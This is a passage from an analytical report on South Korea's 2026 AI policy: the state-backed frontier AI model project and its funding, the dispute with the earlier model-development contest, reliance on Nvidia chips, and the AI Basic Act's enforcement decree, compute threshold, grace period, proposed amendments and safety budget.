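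Even 16 trillion won, about 12 billion dollars, is far less than the largest American companies spend. According to OpenAI's blueprint, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta committed as much as 364 billion dollars to AI in the 2025 financial year. That averages up to 91 billion each, between seven and eight times the whole Korean project. The comparison exaggerates the gap in model development, because these companies also build data centres for cloud customers and other products. It still supports Ryu's decision not to aim for parity with them.

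The project would still be a large step for Korea. Ryu said support on the contest's scale could not keep a developer close to the level of frontier models. Developers who met in November 2026 said GPUs were only part of the problem. They stressed better data, more efficient training and more sharing of technology between Korean companies, according to 한 (2026), in *韓 독파모 개발사 한자리에…"K-AI 경쟁력 높이려면 기술 협력 필수*.

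The private half of the money may be harder to raise. Upstage was struggling to secure funds before its planned share listing even as Anthropic completed a record one, according to *앤트로픽에 돈 몰리는데…IPO 앞둔 업스테이지, 자금 확보 '고심'* (장, 2026). Ryu promised startups a fair chance to take part, but if private investors really must put in trillions of won, a bid will need the backing of a large industrial group.

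Bae first considered giving the project to the contest's two finalists. He told the Assembly that he changed his mind because the jump from about 1,000 GPUs per company to more than 10,000 would look like favouritism. The ministry therefore opened the project to bidding and replaced grants with equity investment. It planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipient as early as February, so that development could begin in March 2027.

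In the autumn, the ministry had still not decided whether to set up a special purpose company, which firm would lead it or whether foreigners could invest. The state-owned Korea Development Bank must also review the investment, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. In mid-October, 유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, complained that companies still couldn't tell what they would gain by joining. The ministry does not appear to have published final bidding rules or named any applicants by early December.

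### The dispute over two programmes

Ryu traced the change of plan to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's transcript of the October briefing, he said the ministry consulted companies and experts from April to mid-June, and they agreed that competition had moved to another level. He concluded that the contest was too small a response. The companies and experts also thought Korea could catch up only if the state stopped spreading its resources across several teams.

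It is less clear how the ministry reached its decision. Bae told the Assembly on 6 October that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the budget authorities, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. He also said that officials had not kept minutes of every meeting. Park Jeong-ha later pressed him for a draft budget that the ministry had reportedly submitted on 29 May. If that draft already included the frontier AI project, the ministry had asked for the money before it finished consulting. Bae offered to let Park's office read the draft but would not hand it over, because the budget authorities objected.

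Bae argues for keeping both programmes because they serve different needs. The contest is meant to supply models for industry and public services, while the frontier AI project is meant to deal with cybersecurity threats and problems that earlier AI could not solve. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University, questions this distinction, since the contest also began as an attempt to build a frontier model. He wants the government to say what the new model should achieve and how long it will take. He also suggests upgrading the existing models and warns against paying twice for the same datasets.

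Han Dong-hoon, who beat Ha in Busan, rejected the explanation that the world had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy." Ryu replied to such criticism that the ministry had described the contest from the start as a game with a moving target. He admitted that AI had changed faster than the government expected, and said officials must be able to show that circumstances justify a change in policy.

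Han has the stronger argument about foresight, because a ministry that expected the target to move had reason to plan for larger investment from the beginning. But Ryu also said that Korean companies had become more capable and that more GPUs were available, and the tax windfall from memory chips made a far larger budget possible. The government could not have counted on any of this in mid-2025.

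The contest's three teams have a more practical complaint. After Ryu's October briefing left reporters unsure of the contest's future, the ministry clarified that night that it would choose two finalists in February and support them through 2027 as planned. The finalists may then join the frontier AI project or adapt their models for particular industries, but they aren't guaranteed a place in the project, and Ryu had not decided whether to give them preference. An industry expert who had judged the contest told 이 that inviting bids for the project in December, before the February result, was bound to confuse the teams. They would have to prepare for both the contest and the bid without knowing how much becoming a finalist would help them.

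### Who would use the models?

Korean developers can point to contracts more easily than to users. In August the ministry chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run "AI for All", the planned free public service, according to 서. Kakao and KT had lost in the contest's first selection. The service's large planned capacity does not show how many people will use it, and people who already like a foreign chatbot may see little reason to switch.

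From March 2027 the state will spend about 20 billion won to give university students access to paid versions of generative AI, according to *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입* (안, 2026). Universities will subscribe jointly to get better terms in a market that 안 describes as foreign and dominated by suppliers. The money comes from the Future Fund, which is also meant to finance the frontier AI project. The subsidy is tiny by comparison, and students shouldn't have to wait for a Korean equivalent, but it suggests that officials don't expect Korean models to meet every need soon.

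Ko Byung-chul thinks the government should become the first customer of Korean AI companies. He wants public bodies to build fewer chatbots of their own and buy commercial Korean services instead, so that startups can show other buyers that they have already supplied a customer. This could help good products win more customers, but it could also sustain weak ones if agencies had to choose Korean services regardless of quality.

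The companies that left the contest have found work without its help:

| Company | Work since elimination |
|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | A defence model with Korea Aerospace Industries; AI for a military command system led by Hanwha Systems; an AI platform with the Bank of Korea |
| NC AI | A defence project with Hyundai Rotem; a welding model for the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean; a 49.4 billion won state project for AI agents |
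| Motif | Motif 4, intended to handle images, sound and video as well as text |

Naver Cloud also won a state contract for a sovereign cybersecurity model in September. The ministry will provide Naver's consortium of 32 companies and institutions with up to 256 B200 GPUs over ten months, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Naver and LG had prepared separate bids but teamed up on the day of the deadline, which put the developers of HyperCLOVA X and Exaone on the same team. SK Telecom recruited Upstage the same day (최, 2026, *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*), but their consortium lost.

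The ministry thus trusted Naver Cloud with a model for national security after eliminating it over a borrowed encoder. That decision is more consistent with Bae's case for specialised AI than with a strict test of origin. The last-minute alliances also suggest that Korean rivals will pool their models and staff when a contract rewards it. The frontier AI project would need them to do so on a larger scale.

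### Dependence on Nvidia

More than four-fifths of the state's money for the frontier AI project would go on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Korea would own those chips and could keep running its models on them after a quarrel with Washington or Nvidia, but it could not be sure of buying the next generation. That matters more for a frontier programme, which has to keep buying newer chips to stay near the leaders, than for a fallback model, which can run for years on old hardware. American controls on AI models may be a reason for Korea to build its own, but possible controls on chips make it doubtful how independent those models would be.

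The government is trying to reduce this dependence. The ministry's 2027 budget includes 800 billion won for its part of the three mega-projects, which include next-generation AI chips and Korean equipment for data centres. The Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI have also worked with teams in the contest. Running finished models on Korean chips is a more realistic first step than training a frontier model on them, and the 10,000 Nvidia GPUs show that the ministry expects training to happen on Nvidia hardware for now. Nvidia needs Korean memory, so an interruption in supply would hurt both sides. That protects Korea better against a commercial dispute than against an order from the American government.

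## How strict should the AI Basic Act's decree be?

The AI Basic Act would cover any Korean frontier model and the foreign models it is supposed to compete with. The Act sets out AI companies' duties to their users and the state, but leaves much of the detail to the government. For instance, it does not specify how much computing power a developer must use before extra safety rules apply, or which foreign companies need a representative in Korea.

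The science ministry fills in these details at three levels. The enforcement decree, which the president signs, sets thresholds and procedures. Ministry notices specify what companies must document and when they must report, and guidelines add examples and forms. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and courts would settle disputes over whether a system is high-impact.

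The decree can also widen the Act's reach by adding fields in which AI can count as high-impact, meaning that it may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The Act itself lists ten, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025): energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions that affect the public, and the assessment of schoolchildren. AI used solely for defence or national security is exempt from the Act.

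### From draft to decree

The ministry missed its end-of-June 2025 target for publishing a draft, as Lee (2026) recounts in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a review for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The ministry took a first draft to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September and explained the outline to reporters on 17 September. A revised draft was open for comment from 12 November to 22 December.

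On 24 December, two days after comments closed, the ministry announced that it would keep the draft largely unchanged. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to apply them flexibly. It had very little time to weigh final objections, although it had been collecting opinions since September. Lee Jae-myung signed the decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect with the Act the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

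Most of the changes favoured companies. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that in September the ministry said it would still investigate companies and order corrections during the grace period. By January it had decided to put off most investigations as well. The November draft required a foreign company to appoint a representative if the ministry asked it for data after an AI incident. The final decree instead requires this once the ministry has fined the company for disobeying an order, which would come much later.

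The safety duty seems to have narrowed too. Baker Botts read the September drafts as applying it to systems that either passed the compute threshold or were designated high-risk. Under the final decree, a system must meet three conditions, one of which is passing the threshold.

### The three sets of duties

The duties apply both to developers and to companies that build services on someone else's AI, such as a shop that connects an overseas language model to its customer service chatbot. The table summarises the final rules, as set out in *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

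| Duty | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the product runs on AI; label output from generative AI |
| Safety | Providers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that meet two further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; set up a risk management system; report the results to the ministry |
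| High-impact AI | Providers of high-impact AI in the listed fields | Plan for risks, explain results, protect users, keep humans in charge, and document all of this |

For most generated output, a company can choose between a visible label and a machine-readable one such as a watermark. Deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognise. A company does not have to give notice or label output if the use of AI is obvious, or if it uses the AI only for internal work.

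Companies must check whether their product is high-impact before they offer it. If they aren't sure, they can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by another 30. A provider of high-impact AI must publish the main points of its plans and the name of the person supervising the system, though it can leave out trade secrets. It must keep its records for five years. Assessing the system's impact on fundamental rights is voluntary, but public agencies are supposed to give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

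### Which models reach the compute threshold?

The safety duty applies only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, use the most advanced technology, and are likely to have broad and serious effects on fundamental rights. The threshold is the total number of operations in training, but the English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), wrongly gives it as operations "per second", and some commentators repeat the mistake. The ministry chose the figure with American rules in mind. California's law on frontier AI uses the same threshold, while the European Union's is ten times lower.

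Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter the model uses, for each token it learns from. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the Korean threshold, but it is enough to pass the European one.

SK Telecom's contest model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters. If it used all of them for every token, it would reach the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens. Models this large usually use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If A.X K2 used a tenth, it would need about 240 trillion tokens, or 12 times as many as in the first example.

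In the contest's second round, the state supplied each team with 768 B200 GPUs. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and 40 percent of that is a reasonable guess for a real training run. At that rate, a team's 768 GPUs would perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in six months, roughly a ninth of the threshold. The safety duty therefore very probably applies to none of the contest's models, unless a team added many more chips of its own.

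The frontier AI project, however, could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its 10,000 GPUs could do so in a little over four months even if they were no faster than B200s, and the Vera Rubin chips the ministry plans to buy are much faster. The first Korean model to pass the threshold may well be one that the ministry helped to pay for. The ministry would then have to decide whether the model met the other two conditions while the state held a stake in its developer.

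In September 2025 the ministry said no model in Korea or abroad had reached 10^26 operations, but it expected some to do so soon. The largest American models have probably passed that level since. The Act covers foreign systems that affect users in Korea, so for now the safety duty falls mainly on foreign developers. The ministry does not appear to have named any system that meets all three conditions.

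### Fines, foreign companies and the grace period

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a representative there if any of these applies:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won.
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won.
- At least a million people a day in Korea used its AI products or services, on average over the last three months of the previous year.
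- The ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation.

The representative reports safety results to the ministry and helps the company with its duties on high-impact AI.

The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users about AI in advance or failing to appoint a representative. For a missing label or a breach of the high-impact duties, the ministry must first order the company to fix the problem, and can fine the company only if it refuses. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), which is 0.003 percent of the revenue at which a foreign company must appoint a representative.

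Companies have had to follow the Act since 22 January 2026, but the ministry has suspended most enforcement for at least a year. During this grace period, it will not normally open investigations, issue the resulting corrective orders or impose fines. It can still investigate exceptional cases that cause serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The grace period doesn't affect other laws, so the privacy regulator, for example, can still act against an AI company.

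### Too strict, too vague or too weak?

The ministry describes its approach as the minimum necessary regulation. It says it put promoting AI ahead of regulating it and tried to avoid duplicating requirements. For example, a maker of medical AI that already meets the equivalent requirements of the Digital Medical Products Act counts as having met those of the AI Basic Act. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, called the decree a cornerstone of Korea's effort to become one of the top three AI powers. An official told The Asia Business Daily that the rules were a guide to help the industry adapt, not meant to punish.

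Bae made a similar argument in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the leading developers to slow down. Bae replied that slowing down was a different matter for a country still catching up than for one in the lead. He wanted Korea to accelerate boldly but with brakes that work, according to *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026). That position is reasonable if the brakes work, but the ministry had agreed not to use most of them at any point in 2026.

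Companies have complained that the rules are both too heavy and too vague, and fixing one problem sometimes makes the other worse. In comments on the first draft, CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, argued that the term "AI business" was too broad and that the decree should separate the duties of developers from those of companies using their models. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI startups said they did not feel ready to comply. At least one lawmaker wanted to delay the Act until 2029. Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, objected to the method itself, arguing that compute thresholds, labels and the high-impact category would produce paperwork without making companies more accountable.

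The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, sent the ministry 19 requests in October 2026. Its first concern was AI that companies build for their own staff and share with affiliates. It is unclear under the Act whether this makes them AI businesses, since each affiliate is a separate legal entity. The federation also wants a narrower definition of generative AI. The current definition covers AI that produces output by imitating the structure of its input data, which could include a system that only calculates a score or a probability. Meeting both requests would make the Act clearer and less burdensome.

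The federation's request on disclosure is less convincing. It wants to replace the public postings about high-impact AI with a duty on developers to give the information to the companies that use their systems. Those companies need it, because developers currently only have to make an effort to provide it. But a person whose loan application an AI system has rejected needs it too, so the ministry could require both the public postings and disclosure to companies.

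Other critics think the decree leaves the Act with almost no force. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, privacy lawyer Min (2025) pointed out that the ministry could have added to the list of high-impact fields in the September draft but chose not to. He also objected that companies using someone else's AI would often have nothing to do if the developer had already complied. He expected real oversight to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which an established agency enforces. Min said the grace period would last several years, while the ministry promised only that it would last at least one. The rest of his criticism still applies to the final rules, and the cap on fines is the best evidence for it.

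Civil society groups worry more about the people AI affects. According to Lee's review for the Stimson Center, they argue that the Act's thresholds are ineffective and that companies face few consequences for breaking it. The National Human Rights Commission warned that the decree was unclear, which would probably create gaps and loopholes. Human rights lawyers add that the Act does little for victims of impersonation or fraud. Lee gives the example of xAI's Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos of people into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a label on such a picture but wouldn't help the person in it.

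Victims in that example have some protection, because a separate Korean law makes it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of someone without consent, even if the maker never meant to distribute them, with up to seven years in prison. Someone who is turned down for a job because of a faulty screening tool may have less protection. The tool's developer has duties under the Act, but an employer that buys it only for its own hiring may count as a user, and the Act places no duties on users. The ministry's promise of flexible enforcement addresses companies' worries about the decree, but not this problem.

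### The first year

*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026. More than 70 percent were about transparency (212) or whether a system was high-impact (117). These numbers suggest that the complaints about vagueness were more than lobbying, though they don't measure how many companies comply.

The guidelines let a company watermark its output invisibly, but it must then also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made it. Companies complain that this makes invisible marks almost useless to them. One legal expert told 조 that it would be more efficient to make model developers responsible for watermarks, since they have the technical means to add them.

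On high-impact AI, Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, says people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant impact". He wants the government to settle this in the Act or a binding decree rather than in a notice. The notices were also late. The ministry announced a draft notice on high-impact duties in March 2026 and one on the safety duty in July, but the Busan Ilbo reported that it had issued neither by 29 October, nine months after the Act took effect. The earlier draft of the safety notice gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, but that deadline was still not final.

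The first amendments to the Act and decree did not address these problems. The Assembly passed the changes to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the original law was in force, and those that needed a new decree took effect on 21 July 2026. They encourage public bodies to buy AI products that the ministry has checked. They also require the government to consult people who have difficulty using AI. The ministry's draft put job seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region in this group, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The check for public buyers is separate from the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, as Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at Hwawoo, explained in August.

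Lawmakers wanted to go further. They introduced nine more amendment bills in the six weeks from 22 June to 3 August 2026, which 안 (2026) surveys in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Several would make the Act stricter:

- Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety.
- Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.
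- Chae Hyun-il, also a Democrat, would require security reviews before public bodies use AI.
- Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work or manages staff.

Others want lighter labelling rules. Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, would drop the label where AI only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would have developers add machine-readable marks and leave visible labels to the companies that offer the service. Both main parties have members who want stricter rules and members who want lighter ones.

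As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced any investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act. This does not show whether companies are obeying the law, because the grace period is still in force. The ministry also does not appear to have decided whether to extend that period beyond January 2027.

The strongest reason to extend the grace period is that the ministry is still revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to 서울신문's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Fining a company for misjudging criteria that the ministry is about to change would be unfair. But this doesn't justify continuing to excuse a company that doesn't tell customers they are talking to a chatbot. Lee's review recommends phasing in enforcement, with higher fines, instead of extending the whole grace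 period. The European Union similarly postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as hiring tools, to December 2027, but has applied its transparency rules since August 2026.

### Spending on safety

The government's budget is another sign of its priorities. Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the president's party, found that the science ministry's AI budget request for 2027 includes 6.149 trillion won for performance and infrastructure (including models, computing and data) and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust (including testing, work on deepfakes and impact assessments). 박 (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the first sum is 224 times the second. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1.

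Much of the gap comes from the planned 3.85 trillion won purchase of GPUs, without which the ratio would be about 84 to 1. Safety spending would also grow by 36 percent under the 2027 request, and testing a model costs far less than training one, so a large gap is to be expected. Still, the 27.4 billion won for safety has to cover a lot of work, and the ministry is requesting almost as much, 25 billion, just to train specialists for the frontier AI project.

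The Korean AI Safety Institute does some of that safety work. The government set it up in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act, which now gives it a legal basis. The institute studies AI risks and cooperates with others on safety, but the ministry has the power to investigate companies and order changes. In late September 2026, the ministry began work with private experts on a national master plan for AI safety, according to 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026).
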